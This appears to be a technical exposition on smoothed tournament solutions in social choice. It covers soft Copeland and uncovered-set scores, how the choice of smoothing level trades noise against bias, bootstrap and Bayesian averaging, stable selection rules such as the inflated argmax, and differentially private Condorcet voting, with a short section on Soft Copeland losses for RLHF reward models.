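A soft Copeland score is not necessarily better than the ordinary one at finding a tournament solution's winners. Alqithami tested both on simulated data with noisy and missing comparisons, using F1, which measures the overlap between two sets from 0 to 1. With 12 alternatives, both had an F1 of 0.544 for recovering the true uncovered set. With 64 alternatives and the top cycle as the target, the soft score had an F1 of 0.408 and the ordinary one 0.396.

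### The general argument

The same reasoning applies to any score that an analyst computes from soft edges in a series of continuous steps:

1. At a fixed τ above zero, every soft edge is a continuous function of its win rate.
2. Every later step is continuous too. Sums, averages, products, maximums and minimums all qualify.
3. Applying one continuous function to the output of another gives a continuous function.
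4. The final score is therefore a continuous function of the win rates.

Alqithami uses this argument for soft versions of the top cycle and the uncovered set. The argument fails if any step has a jump. If the analyst computes soft scores and then labels everything above 0.5 a winner, that last step violates the second premise. Smoothing after a majority threshold doesn't remove the jump. Copeland's rule, for example, adds up its arrows continuously, but the arrows themselves jump when a win rate crosses the threshold.

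Continuity guarantees only that small enough errors have small effects, while a Lipschitz constant limits how large the effect can be relative to the error. If one step magnifies a difference by at most L, and the next magnifies the result by at most M, the two steps together magnify the original difference by at most LM.

The constants of common steps are easy to find if we measure a set of errors by the largest one. An average, a maximum or a minimum has a constant of 1. The product of two numbers between 0 and 1 has a constant of 2, and the product of three has a constant of 3. At τ = 0.05, each soft edge has a constant of 5, so multiplying three of them gives 5 × 3 = 15. Long calculations can have very large constants. The actual effect of an error is often much smaller, because the constant describes the case where every step magnifies the error as much as possible.

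All of this holds only for a fixed smoothing level τ. The constant for a single soft edge is 5 at τ = 0.05, 25 at τ = 0.01 and 250 at τ = 0.001, and it grows without bound as τ approaches zero. At any smoothing level, moving a win rate from τ below one half to τ above it raises the soft edge from 0.27 to 0.73. If an analyst collects more data and lowers τ in proportion to the shrinking errors, the soft edges may therefore become no more stable.

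This matters because some methods change τ as they run. Alqithami suggests lowering it from 1 to 0.01 during training, which raises the constant from 0.25 to 25. The stability of the finished scores depends on the final value of τ. Choosing τ from the data can also make the scores unstable, because a tiny change in the data could change the choice. In the four-alternative example, switching τ from 0.05 to 0.01 would make b's score jump from 0.60 to 0.66.

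### Smoothing learned rewards

*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) also smooths Copeland's rule, but applies the smoothing to differences between learned rewards during training, not to estimated win rates. The paper concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers from a language model and a second model learns to give each answer a numerical reward that fits those comparisons. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards.

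Let Δ be the reward of answer a minus the reward of answer b. For each human comparison, the Soft Copeland loss is

loss = −y·s(Δ) + (λ/2)·Δ², where s(Δ) = tanh[β(σ(Δ/τ) − 1/2)].

Here y is +1 if the person preferred a and −1 if they preferred b, and tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. Training minimizes the average loss, so the first term favours rewards that rank a and b as the person did. Once the rewards differ clearly, increasing the difference lowers this term very little, just as Copeland's rule gives no extra credit for a large majority.

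The parameter β controls how close s can get to −1 and 1. With β = 1, s stays between about −0.46 and 0.46. The steepest slope of s is β/(4τ), again the product of Lipschitz constants: 1/(4τ) for the logistic step, β for the multiplication and 1 for tanh.

The term with λ penalises large reward differences. Without it, unless people were exactly split, the average loss for a pair would keep falling as Δ grew, so no finite rewards would minimise it. An and colleagues prove that, with the penalty, the best Δ for a single pair is finite and favours the majority's choice, or is zero if people are exactly split.

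Their limit theorem is about the average of s(Δ) over an answer's opponents. As β grows, s approaches +1 wherever the answer has the higher reward and −1 wherever it has the lower one. The average becomes the number of wins minus the number of losses, divided by the number of opponents, if all opponents are equally likely. (The theorem then also lets τ go to zero, but this changes nothing, because the limit in β no longer depends on τ.)

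However, a win in the theorem means that one answer has a higher reward than another, not that a majority of people prefer it. Each answer has a single reward, so these wins can never form a cycle, and the answer with the highest reward beats all the others by definition. The theorem doesn't establish that training will rank the answers in Copeland's order for the human majorities.

For large β, the loss leads to a different rule, Kemeny's, if people compare every pair equally often. Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons. The loss has the same effect because its first term becomes −1 for each comparison that the rewards match and +1 for each one they contradict. The penalty doesn't prevent this, since the rewards can move closer together without changing order. Kemeny's and Copeland's rules both choose a Condorcet winner when there is one, but they can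 disagree when there is none. With a very strong penalty, all the reward differences are small, so s is nearly linear over them and the rewards follow the Borda order.

An and colleagues also propose a Soft Kemeny loss, σ(−yΔ/τ), and compare both losses with the standard Bradley–Terry loss. Their experiments use simulated preferences among 5, 7 or 9 alternatives, with one adjustable reward per alternative. Some sets of preferences follow a clear order, while others contain near-ties or cycles. The standard loss failed to recover the Copeland winner in the sets with cycles and near-ties. The Soft Copeland loss recovered it reliably when the majorities were stable, but was sensitive to near-ties, as Copeland's rule itself is.

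In another experiment, each comparison came from one of several hidden contexts with different preferences. The standard loss often missed the Condorcet winner. The Soft Copeland loss chose it whenever it was stable, and the Soft Kemeny loss always did. These results fit the Kemeny limit and Copeland's rule equally well, because both choose the Condorcet winner.

The general continuity argument doesn't cover rewards learned this way, because the minimizer of a loss doesn't always change continuously with the data. With only one pair it does, and near an even split the best Δ is roughly (2P − 1)β/(4λτ), where P is the share of people who prefer a. With several alternatives, the loss can have two separate local minima, and a small change in the data can make the other one lower and change the rewards abruptly. An and colleagues left their noise experiments out of the paper, so the paper's only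 experimental evidence on this question is the sensitivity they report for near-ties.

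## How much to smooth

With a small τ, noise in the win rates still affects the scores, while a large τ makes real majorities harder to distinguish from ties. More data reduces the noise but doesn't undo the blurring from a large τ, so the right amount of smoothing depends on how many comparisons there are and how narrow the important majorities are.

### Noise and bias

Suppose a and b are exactly tied and have met m times. The majority threshold is then a coin flip at any sample size. The soft edge does better. The estimated win rate has a standard error of 0.5/√m, and near one half the soft edge magnifies errors by 1/(4τ), so the edge has a standard deviation of about

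1/(4τ) · 0.5/√m = 1/(8τ√m).

At τ = 0.05 this is 0.25 for 100 comparisons and 0.025 for 10,000. The first figure is a little high because the curve flattens away from one half, and the true value is about 0.21. As the data grow, separate analysts increasingly agree that the edge is close to one half.

The disadvantage of smoothing is that it biases the edges. If we want to know who has the majority, a pair with a true win rate of 0.55 should have an edge of 1, but at τ = 0.05 its edge settles at 0.73 however many comparisons we collect. An edge with margin Δ falls short of 1 by 1/(1 + e^(Δ/τ)), which goes to zero only if τ does. The noise at a tie goes to zero only if τ√m grows without limit. τ must therefore shrink to zero more slowly than 1/√m to remove both the bias and the noise.

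The table compares three ways of setting τ, all starting from 0.05 at 100 comparisons. The first number in each cell is the noise at an exact tie, from the formula above, and the second is the shortfall of an edge with a true win rate of 0.55.

| Comparisons per pair | τ stays at 0.05 | τ shrinks like 1/√m | τ shrinks like 1/m^(1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25, 0.27 | 0.25, 0.27 | 0.25, 0.27 |
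| 10,000 | 0.025, 0.27 | 0.25, under 0.001 | 0.08, 0.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0025, 0.27 | 0.25, under 0.001 | 0.025, under 0.001 |

Only the last column improves on both counts, and it does so slowly. After a million comparisons τ is 0.005, so a true win rate of 0.501 still gets an edge of only 0.55, even though the estimate is by then on the correct side of one half 98 percent of the time.

For a given amount of data, there may be no good value of τ. Suppose we want the noise at a tie to be at most 0.1 and the edges of real majorities to come within 0.05 of 1. The noise limit requires τ to be at least 1.25/√m, and the bias limit requires it to be at most about a third of the margin. Both can be met only for majorities of about 54 percent or more with 10,000 comparisons per pair, and about 88 percent or more with 100.

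Statisticians who rank hospitals, schools or journals have the same difficulty, because a rank is one plus the number of rivals with a higher score, and each of those comparisons gives a yes-or-no result. Xie, Singh and Zhang (2009), in *Confidence Intervals for Population Ranks in the Presence of Ties*, warn that the usual bootstrap and Bayesian intervals for ranks can miss the true rank too often when there are ties or near-ties. They define a smoothed rank, which replaces each yes-or-no result with an S-shaped function of the difference between two scores. The soft Copeland score is built the same way, but uses margins instead of score differences.

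In *Confidence Intervals for Recursive Journal Impact Factors*, König, Stern and Tol (2022) applied the method to 319 economics journals. Following Xie and colleagues, they set the smoothing level in proportion to the square root of a standard error. The standard error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, so this is the schedule in the last column of the table. The 95 percent intervals for a journal's rank were 98 places wide on average, compared with 53 for the ordinary bootstrap. The result depended heavily on the smoothing level. When they used the standard deviation of the difference between two journals' scores instead, the average width rose to 183 places.

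### Comparisons needed for a smoothed score

Alqithami's soft top-cycle score is computed from the soft edges. A chain of wins is as strong as its weakest edge, and *a*'s connection to a rival is as strong as the strongest chain from *a* to that rival. The score of *a* is the strength of its weakest connection. Alqithami proves that if every win rate is off by at most *e*, this score is off by at most *e*/(4τ).

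To keep the score within s of its value at the true win rates, it is therefore enough to keep every error below 4τs. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then give a sufficient number of comparisons per pair, just as they did for the majority tournament, with 4τs in place of the smallest margin. For 95 percent confidence, this is

m = ln(n(n − 1)/0.05) / (32τ²s²).

For ten alternatives and s = 0.1, this requires about 9,400 comparisons per pair at τ = 0.05 and 2,300 at τ = 0.1. Alqithami also defines a soft score for the uncovered set. Its bound is three times as large, so it requires nine times as many comparisons, about 84,000 at τ = 0.05 and 21,000 at τ = 0.1.

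The formula does not depend on the margin, so 9,400 comparisons are enough whether the closest pair's win rate is 0.60 or exactly 0.50. Under the earlier formula, recovering the whole tournament required 37,500 comparisons when the smallest margin was 0.01, and no number is enough if a pair is exactly tied.

However, the two formulas give different guarantees. The one for smoothed scores guarantees only that the score is close to what perfect data would give at the same τ, not that it is near 1 for members of the top cycle and near 0 for the rest.

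Alqithami's version has a further source of bias. It uses smooth approximations to the maximum and minimum, with their own smoothing parameter γ, so that a model can learn from the scores during training. The approximate maximum of r numbers can lie as much as γ·ln r below the true one, and these errors can build up along a chain. At γ = 0.035 and with 12 alternatives, the theoretical limit on this bias is 0.95, which is too loose to be useful for a score between 0 and 1. In exact test tournaments with long chains, the average error of the top-cycle score rose from 0.22 with 8 alternatives to 0.85 with 96. Someone who only wants to score alternatives can avoid this part of the bias by using the ordinary maximum and minimum, which are also continuous.

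### A Condorcet winner in second place

Bias can put alternatives in the wrong order even when the win rates are known exactly. In an example from Alqithami, a beats both b and c with probability 0.501, and b beats c with probability 0.9. Alternative a is the Condorcet winner, so it is the only member of both the top cycle and the uncovered set.

The soft uncovered-set score follows the definition of covering in three steps:

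1. An objection to "c covers a" is an alternative b that a beats and c does not. Its strength is D(a,b)·(1 − D(c,b)).
2. The strength of the cover is D(c,a) times one minus the strongest objection.
3. The score of a is one minus the strongest cover of a by any rival.

At τ = 0.035, b covers a more strongly than a covers b, even though a narrowly beats b. The soft edges from a to b and from a to c are both 0.507, and the edge from b to c is almost exactly 1. The edge from b to a is 0.493. The only possible objection to b covering a is c, which has almost no weight because b beats c decisively, so the cover has a strength of 0.493. The edge from a to b is slightly stronger, at 0.507, but a barely beats c while b beats it decisively. The objection to a covering b therefore has a weight of 0.493, which reduces the strength of that cover to 0.507 × 0.507, or 0.257.

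With ordinary maximums, the scores would be 0.51 for a, 0.74 for b and 0.25 for c. Alqithami's smooth maximum changes them slightly, as the table shows, but keeps their order. The soft Copeland score has the same problem.

| | Soft uncovered set, τ = 0.035 | Soft Copeland, τ = 0.035 | Soft uncovered set, τ = 0.00035 | Soft Copeland, τ = 0.00035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
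| b | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| c | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Reducing τ by a factor of 100 corrects the order. In the third column, only the soft edges' τ changes; the smooth maximum's parameter stays at 0.035. The soft uncovered-set score ranks *a* first once τ is below about 0.002, and the soft Copeland score does so once τ is below about 0.0014.

But with estimated win rates, such a small τ needs an enormous amount of data. At τ = 0.001, a has a soft Copeland score of 0.73 and b has 0.63. By the formula above, holding the scores of three alternatives within even 0.1 takes about 15 million comparisons per pair, whereas the plain threshold needs only 2.4 million to get all three majorities right. Smoothing therefore doesn't reduce the data needed to find a Condorcet winner who leads by a tenth of a percentage point.

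Putting b first is a mistake if the goal is to recover the uncovered set, but it is right by Borda's standard, as with the two evenly matched leaders in the earlier example. The Borda score is 0.70 for b and 0.50 for a.

### Averaging over possible tournaments

Another approach keeps the majority threshold but applies it to many tournaments that are consistent with the data, then averages the results. Alqithami does this with a Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution for the unknown win rates given the recorded comparisons. Each round draws a win rate for each pair from its posterior, applies the threshold, and finds the uncovered set. The share of rounds in which an alternative belongs to the set estimates its probability of membership. The bootstrap works similarly, except that each round resamples the recorded comparisons with replacement.

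For a single pair with an estimated win rate P̂ from m comparisons, both methods give an edge probability of about Φ(2√m(P̂ − 1/2)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This S-shaped curve closely resembles a soft edge with τ of about 0.3/√m. Averaging therefore smooths too, and it automatically smooths less as comparisons accumulate, with τ falling from about 0.03 after 100 comparisons to 0.003 after 10,000.

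In the example with the 0.501 majorities, this sharpening eventually puts a first. Suppose a has the same probability p of beating b as of beating c, and b is certain to beat c. Then a is in the uncovered set when it beats b, so its probability of being in the set is p. Alternative b is in the set unless a beats both rivals, so its probability is 1 − p². If the recorded win rates equal the true ones, 10,000 comparisons per pair give probabilities of 0.58 for a and 0.66 for b. The probability for a overtakes that for b at about 22,500 comparisons per pair, and at a million the probabilities are 0.98 for a and 0.04 for b.

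At an exact tie, however, the automatic smoothing level shrinks too fast. It falls like 1/√m, the middle schedule in the first table, so the noise persists however large the sample. For large m, 2√m(P̂ − 1/2) follows a standard normal distribution across repeated samples, so applying Φ gives an edge probability spread evenly between 0 and 1. An analyst who records 55 wins in 100 gets an edge probability of 0.84, and so does one who records 5,050 in 10,000. One analyst in ten will get a probability below 0.05 or above 0.95, although neither alternative is ahead.

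*Analyzing Bagging* (Bühlmann and Yu, 2002) calculates the effect of smoothing by bagging, which averages a prediction over bootstrap samples. Averaging a yes-or-no threshold reduces its variance at the tie from 1/4 to 1/12, but more data does not reduce it further. Averaging also lowers the mean squared error when the true value is within about 2.3 standard errors of the threshold. Further away, the plain threshold is rarely wrong, so there is little error for averaging to remove.

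The same thing happens in evolutionary biology. When three species split from a common ancestor at the same moment, no two are more closely related to each other than to the third, so none of the three possible family trees is better than the others. *Fair-balance paradox, star-tree paradox, and Bayesian phylogenetics* (2007) confirms that, even with unlimited data, a Bayesian analysis can give one of these trees a high probability, and that the probabilities vary from one data set to the next instead of settling at one third each. The paper finds two effective remedies, both of which change the prior (the distribution assumed before seeing the data). One gives the exact tie a positive probability of its own, and the other concentrates the prior more tightly around the tie as the data grow.

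Drawing smaller samples fixes the bootstrap. Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, prove that the standard bootstrap distribution of a rank doesn't converge when there are ties. It does converge if each round draws only k of the m observations, where k grows but becomes a vanishing fraction of m. For a single pair, the smoothing level is then about 0.3/√k, which still goes to zero, but more slowly than 1/√m, as it should. Hall and Miller find that with a fixed number of items to rank, the best k grows like √m. The smoothing level then shrinks like 1/m^(1/4), the same rate that Xie and colleagues reached by a different argument.

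Hall and Miller studied a ranking of 75 secondary schools in New South Wales by the share of exams that earned a credit. The standard bootstrap's 95 percent intervals for the ranks averaged more than 14 places wide. Drawing only 35.5 percent of each school's exams made them 58 percent wider. Smaller samples can still give misleading results for some near-ties, because the theory requires each difference between schools to be either clearly larger than the noise in the small samples or clearly smaller than the noise in the full data.

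### Exact probabilities and simulation

Averaging uses random draws because exact calculation is rarely practical. Ten alternatives form 45 pairs, which give about 35 trillion possible tournaments. An alternative's expected number of wins is simply the sum of its edge probabilities, but its probability of having the most wins depends on how all the results combine.

Saarinen, Goldsmith and Tovey (2015), in *Probabilistic Copeland Tournaments*, prove that computing this probability is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody knows a fast method for such problems. The result holds even if every game is either certain or a fair coin toss. In the proof, one team wins exactly when every team in a certain group wins half of its coin-toss games. That team's probability of winning therefore gives the number of ways to direct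 a graph's edges so that each point has as many arrows coming in as going out. Counting those ways was already known to be #P-complete.

Simulation gives a good approximation for most purposes. Alqithami notes that with S independent draws, the probability that any of n membership shares is off by more than ε is at most 2n·exp(−2Sε²). About 1,200 draws are therefore enough to estimate the shares of ten alternatives to within 0.05, with 95 percent confidence. More draws reduce simulation error, but they can't make up for a lack of comparisons or a poor model of the data. Simulation also fails for very small probabilities. Saarinen and colleagues describe a team that can win overall only if it wins all n − 2 of its coin-toss games. With 30 teams, the chance is about one in 270 million, and no realistic number of draws would distinguish it from zero.

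### What a soft score means

A soft score of 0.6 does not mean that an alternative has a 60 percent chance of belonging to the uncovered set. If there are no comparisons at all, every soft edge is one half. Every objection then has a strength of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, every cover has a strength of 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, and every alternative gets a score of 5/8. Alqithami shows that this holds for three or more alternatives and at every smoothing level.

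The probability that alternative *a* belongs to the uncovered set differs from its soft score of 5/8. With three alternatives and every result a coin toss, there are eight equally likely tournaments. Six have a Condorcet winner, and *a* is that winner in two of them. The remaining two tournaments are cycles, in which all three alternatives are uncovered. So *a* is in the uncovered set in four of the eight tournaments, a probability of 1/2. As the number of alternatives grows, this probability approaches 1, while the soft score stays at 5/8.

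A soft score of 5/8 can therefore reflect no evidence at all, and it is higher than the 0.53 that alternative a received as a Condorcet winner with known win rates. A cut-off of one half would admit every alternative if nobody had compared any of them.

The shares from posterior averaging are probabilities only if the method's assumptions hold. Alqithami's version assumes the pairs are independent, which is doubtful for ranked ballots. It still recovered uncovered sets better than the soft score did in a test on recorded rankings.

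## From stable scores to a stable choice

Soft scores vary continuously with the win rates, but most users want a winner or a shortlist. Picking the highest score, the k highest scores or every score above a cut-off adds another yes-or-no step, so a small change in the win rates can again change the selection abruptly. This now happens where two scores tie or where a score meets the cut-off.

The ten-alternative example, in which only the pair 1 and 10 is close, shows how large this jump can be. The table gives the soft top-cycle scores at τ = 0.05, computed with ordinary maximums and minimums. Alternative 1 can reach every rival through soft edges of 0.982. The best route from each of the other nine to 1 ends with the edge from 10 to 1, which is only 0.495.

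| | P(1,10) = 0.501 | P(1,10) = 0.499 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of alternative 1 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Score of each other alternative | 0.495 | 0.505 |
| Chosen with a cut-off of 0.50 | 1 | all ten |
| Chosen with a cut-off of 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

The error moves nine scores by only 0.01, but all nine cross the cut-off of one half. This cut-off undoes the smoothing at every τ. A soft edge is above one half exactly when its win rate is, so a candidate's score is above one half exactly when chains of majority wins lead from it to every rival. The chosen set is therefore the ordinary top cycle.

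### Every choice jumps somewhere

No selection rule can avoid jumps unless it ignores the win rates. Suppose a rule assigns each table of win rates an outcome from a finite list, where an outcome may be a single winner, a set of winners or a complete ranking. Because a finite list has no intermediate outcomes, the rule is continuous only if small enough changes to any table leave its outcome the same. A rule with this property gives the same outcome for every table.

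To prove this, take any two tables P and Q and move from one to the other in a straight line:

P_t = (1 − t)P + tQ, with t rising from 0 to 1.

Every table on the line from P to Q is valid, because its entries lie between 0 and 1 and the two win rates of each pair add up to 1. Let x be the outcome at P, and let t* be the furthest point before which the outcome is always x. By continuity, the outcome is constant in a small interval around t*. It is x just before t*, so it is also x at t* and just after it. If t* came before Q, it would therefore not be the furthest such point. So t* is Q, and the outcome at Q is x.

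Similarly, if two sets of recorded comparisons give different winners, we can turn one set into the other by changing one comparison at a time, and at some step a single change will switch the winner. An analyst can try to keep that switching point away from the data at hand, report probabilities instead of a winner, or accept a less specific answer.

### The gap condition

If every win rate is off by at most e, and the score has Lipschitz constant L, each score moves by at most Le. The lowest score in the top k can fall by Le, and the highest score outside it can rise by Le. The top k therefore stay the same if

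gap between the k-th and (k + 1)-th scores > 2Le.

Alqithami states this condition for the soft top-cycle score, where L is 1/(4τ), and the soft uncovered-set score, where L is 3/(4τ). For a cut-off, the matching condition is that every score differs from the cut-off by more than Le. Both conditions can also be checked on the estimated scores, and if they hold there, the true scores give the same choice.

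In the example, L is 5 and the gap between first and second place is 0.487, so alternative 1 keeps the highest score if every error is below 0.487/10, or about 0.048. With a cut-off of 0.75, the nearest score is 0.232 away, which allows errors of up to 0.046. The ordinary top cycle can change once errors exceed 0.001. The formula based on Hoeffding's inequality gives about 1,600 comparisons per pair to keep all errors below 0.048 with 95 percent confidence, and 3.75 million to get every majority right.

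The condition doesn't help with every k. A top-two list has no protection here, because nine alternatives tie for second place.

A stable choice can also be the wrong one. In the earlier example, where a is the Condorcet winner with two 0.501 majorities, the soft Copeland score at τ = 0.035 puts b ahead of a by 0.24. The gap condition then guarantees that b stays first for errors of up to 0.016.

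A cut-off that suits one group of tournaments may not suit another. In one of Alqithami's experiments, a cut-off tuned on tournaments with 12 alternatives selected an average of 29 alternatives from tournaments with 48, although the true uncovered sets averaged 13.

### Choosing by lottery

A rule can also give each alternative a probability and draw the winner at random. Probabilities can change gradually, so the impossibility result doesn't apply to them. But a continuous lottery can't always choose the Condorcet winner with certainty.

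Two alternatives are enough to prove this. Let p be the probability of choosing a when its win rate against b is P. If the Condorcet winner is always chosen, p is 1 whenever P is above one half and 0 whenever P is below it, so p can't be continuous at one half. The same conflict arises with more alternatives if a and b beat all the others by wide margins and we vary only P.

Making the lottery more stable widens the range of win rates in which the winner is uncertain. If p changes by at most L times the change in P, then P must change by at least 1/L for p to go from 0 to 1. A lottery that treats a and b alike can make the winner certain only when its win rate is at least 1/2 + 1/(2L), which is 0.60 for L = 5. A straight ramp from p = 0 at 0.40 to p = 1 at 0.60 reaches this limit, and it chooses an alternative with a win rate of 0.51 with probability 0.55. Maximal lotteries always give a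 Condorcet winner probability 1, as *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) explains, so with two alternatives p jumps from 0 to 1 as the win rate crosses 0.50.

Even if the probabilities are stable, the drawn winner may not be. Two analysts with identical data who each choose a with probability p = 0.5 will announce different winners half the time if they draw separately. They can avoid most of this by agreeing on one random number between 0 and 1 and choosing a if it is below p. If their data differ slightly, they will then disagree only when the number falls between their two values of p.

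Sakaue, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity and Differential Privacy in Metric Voting with Distortion below Three*, study how much one voter can affect a lottery over candidates. They treat voters and candidates as points in a space, where each voter prefers closer candidates. A rule's distortion is the largest possible ratio of the chosen candidate's average distance from the voters to the best candidate's average distance. Under any deterministic rule with finite distortion, removing one voter can have a large effect however many voters there are, even with two candidates.

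Their lottery limits that effect to the order of (log n + 1)/M, for n candidates and M voters. It draws a short list of candidates, with probabilities that fall exponentially as the list's worst-case cost rises, and then picks a winner from the list at random. The lottery's distortion stays below 3, the best that a deterministic rule can guarantee. No rule with finite distortion can reduce the effect of one voter below the order of 1/M, which leaves little room for improvement. However, the researchers don't give an efficient way to compute the lottery.

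### Reporting more than one winner

When the top scores are close, an analyst can report a set of alternatives instead of a single winner. The set must still change at some point as the data change, but a selection rule can require sets from similar data to share at least one member. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024) developed such a rule for classifiers in *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax*, and it works for any list of scores.

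The analyst chooses the rule's radius, r. An alternative belongs to the inflated argmax if some list of scores less than r away from the actual one puts it at least r/√2 ahead of every rival. Distances are Euclidean, as for the stability radius. Soloff and colleagues prove that if two lists are less than r apart, their inflated argmaxes share at least one alternative.

The inflated argmax returns only the leader if its score is at least r/√2 above the runner-up's, and otherwise returns more than one alternative. A simpler rule, which keeps every alternative within r/√2 of the top score, gives the same guarantee but can return larger sets. For scores of 0.65, 0.62 and 0.585 and r = 0.1, the simpler rule keeps all three, while the inflated argmax drops the third. Soloff and colleagues show that among rules that have this guarantee, treat all alternatives alike and always include the highest-scoring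 one, none returns a single alternative more often than the inflated argmax.

Using this with soft scores requires an r at least as large as the combined error in the scores. If each of n scores moves by at most Le, the whole list moves by at most √n·Le in Euclidean distance. For the soft Copeland scores of the ten alternatives at τ = 0.05, L is 5, so win-rate errors of up to e = 0.01 give a bound of √10 × 5 × 0.01, or about 0.158. With r = 0.16, the rule returns alternatives 1 and 2, whose scores are 0.929 and 0.875, and leaves out the third, whose score is 0.768.

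*Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) attributes the benefit to the set already including, near a tie, the options on both sides of the boundary. This is right at the tie, but the set still changes at other boundaries, where the runner-up enters or leaves. The guarantee also covers only one small change at a time. Two small changes in the same direction can replace the winner completely, by moving the set from {a} to {a, b} and then to {b}.

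Soloff and colleagues tested the rule on 10,000 images of clothing in ten categories, using a small neural network trained on 60,000 others. They removed one training image at a time, for 500 different images, and checked whether the answers before and after each removal shared a category.

| Method | Worst share of removals with no common answer | Correct single answer | Average number of answers |
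|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 100% | 87.9% | 1.000 |
| Inflated argmax | 100% | 87.3% | 1.015 |
| Bagging, highest score | 96.6% | 89.3% | 1.000 |
| Bagging, inflated argmax | 0% | 88.6% | 1.018 |

The first column of figures is for the least stable test image. Bagging stabilizes the scores and the inflated argmax stabilizes the choice between them, so neither was enough alone. Together they removed the instability with little downside. For the combination, a theorem guarantees that with exact averaging over half-size samples and r = 0.05, at most about 0.6 percent of removals lead to contradictory answers, whatever the data or learning method.

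In *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems*, Liang, Soloff and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to shortlists and rankings. They note that much of the earlier theory assumes a minimum gap between scores, although many of the top films in Netflix's rating data have almost identical averages. Their inflated top-k keeps the k − 1 highest scores and adds the inflated argmax of the rest. If two lists of scores are less than r apart, the resulting shortlists share at least k members. In the ten-alternative example, a top-two list based on the soft top-cycle score would contain all ten, because nine are tied for second place.

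For a full ranking, Liang and colleagues return a set of possible rankings. A ranking belongs to the set if the item in each position is in the inflated argmax of the items not yet placed. Two similar lists of scores always produce sets that share at least one ranking, but the sets can be very large. Five tied items produce 120 rankings.

### Leaving pairs undecided

Another option is to draw an arrow only when the data clearly support it, and to report only what holds however the undecided pairs turn out. Alqithami gives an example in which a beats b and b beats c, but nobody has compared a with c. The uncovered set contains only a if a beats c, and all three if c beats a. So a is certainly a member, while b and c are undetermined. Treating the missing win rate as one half would hide this distinction.

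Two tests, which use only the known arrows, classify the alternatives:

- An alternative is certainly in the uncovered set if it has a known path of at most two steps to every rival.
- An alternative v is certainly outside it if some u is known to beat v and, for every other alternative w, either w is known to beat v or u is known to beat w.

With sampled data, we can treat an arrow as known when a confidence interval for its win rate lies entirely above or entirely below one half. For ten alternatives with 1,000 comparisons per pair, intervals of ±0.061 around the estimates contain all 45 true win rates at once with at least 95 percent confidence. In the ten-alternative example, if the estimates are close to the true values, only the arrow between 1 and 10 remains unknown. The tests then put alternative 1 in the uncovered set and 3 to 9 outside it. Alternatives 2 and 10, which entered the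 set when that arrow reversed, remain undetermined.

The top cycle leaves more alternatives undetermined. *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions* (2026) proves that an alternative is outside the top cycle in every completion only if it is outside some group whose members are all known to beat everyone not in the group. No such group exists here while the result between alternatives 1 and 10 is undecided, so alternative 1 is certain to be in the top cycle and the other nine may or may not be.

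A few arrows can be enough to guarantee that an alternative is among the winners. *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports* (2025) studies the smallest such sets of arrows and finds that, under a given rule, they are the same size for every winner. For the uncovered set, n − 1 arrows are enough, because the known paths need only one arrow into each rival. With ten alternatives, that is nine of the 45 arrows.

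The drawback is that there may be no certain winner. If the open pair is 1 and 2 instead, neither has a known path to the other, so neither is a certain winner, even though the tests rule out every other alternative. An arrow also changes abruptly from open to known when its interval no longer contains one half. But if one report lists an alternative as a certain member and another lists it as a certain non-member, at least one of their intervals must be wrong.

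### Limiting the effect of one ballot

Research on privacy leads to a similar requirement, because an election result that depends heavily on one ballot can reveal that ballot. A voting rule is ε-differentially private if changing one ballot can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy. A deterministic rule that doesn't always choose the same winner can't satisfy this for any ε, because for some set of ballots, changing one raises an outcome's probability from 0 to 1.

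*Differentially Private Condorcet Voting* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) proves that no differentially private rule can always choose the Condorcet winner. Starting from any set of ballots, we can make any alternative b the Condorcet winner by moving it to the top of enough ballots, one ballot at a time. If the rule always chose the Condorcet winner, every other alternative would then have probability zero. Differential privacy lets each step change a probability only by a limited factor, so those alternatives must have had probability zero at the start. But b could be any alternative, so every alternative would have had probability zero at the start, which is impossible.

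They also show that a private rule can't guarantee the Condorcet winner more than e^ε times the probability of every other alternative. One ballot can sometimes change the Condorcet winner from a to b. If the rule guarantees a ratio of α, the odds of a against b must then fall from at least α to at most 1/α, a factor of at least α². But one ballot can change each of the two probabilities by a factor of at most e^ε, and so the odds by at most e^(2ε). Therefore α ≤ e^ε.

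Li, Liu and colleagues showed in *Trading Off Voting Axioms for Privacy* (2023) that a simple rule reaches this limit. The rule gives the Condorcet winner probability e^ε/(e^ε + n − 1) and divides the rest equally. With ten alternatives and ε = 1, the Condorcet winner has a 23 percent chance and each of the others about 8.5 percent. The rule ignores margins, so even a unanimous favourite gets only 23 percent. It also gives no protection against choosing a Condorcet loser, an alternative that loses to every other. If a rule guarantees every other alternative at least η times the loser's probability, then αη can't exceed e^ε, so improving one guarantee can weaken the other.

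Other private rules do use margins. One from the 2022 paper draws each arrow at random, with a probability given by a logistic function of the difference in votes, and redraws them all until some alternative beats all the others. An alternative's chance of winning is proportional to the product of its soft edges, with τ = 1/(λM) for M voters and a noise parameter λ. This rule can favour the wrong alternative near a tie. In Li and colleagues' example, 51 voters rank five candidates in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and 50 voters rank them 2, 3, 4, 5, 1. Candidate 1 beats every rival by 51 to 50, but at λ = 0.5 candidate 2 wins 81 percent of the time and candidate 1 wins 19 percent.

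Privacy reduces accuracy much less when an election isn't close. *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting* (Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues, 2026) measures the margin of victory in ballots. Its rule gives the correct result a weight of 1 and every other possible result a weight of e^(−ε·margin/2). With ten alternatives and ε = 1, there are ten incorrect results, counting "no Condorcet winner" as one. The correct result then has a probability of 14 percent if the margin is one ballot and 98 percent if it is twelve.

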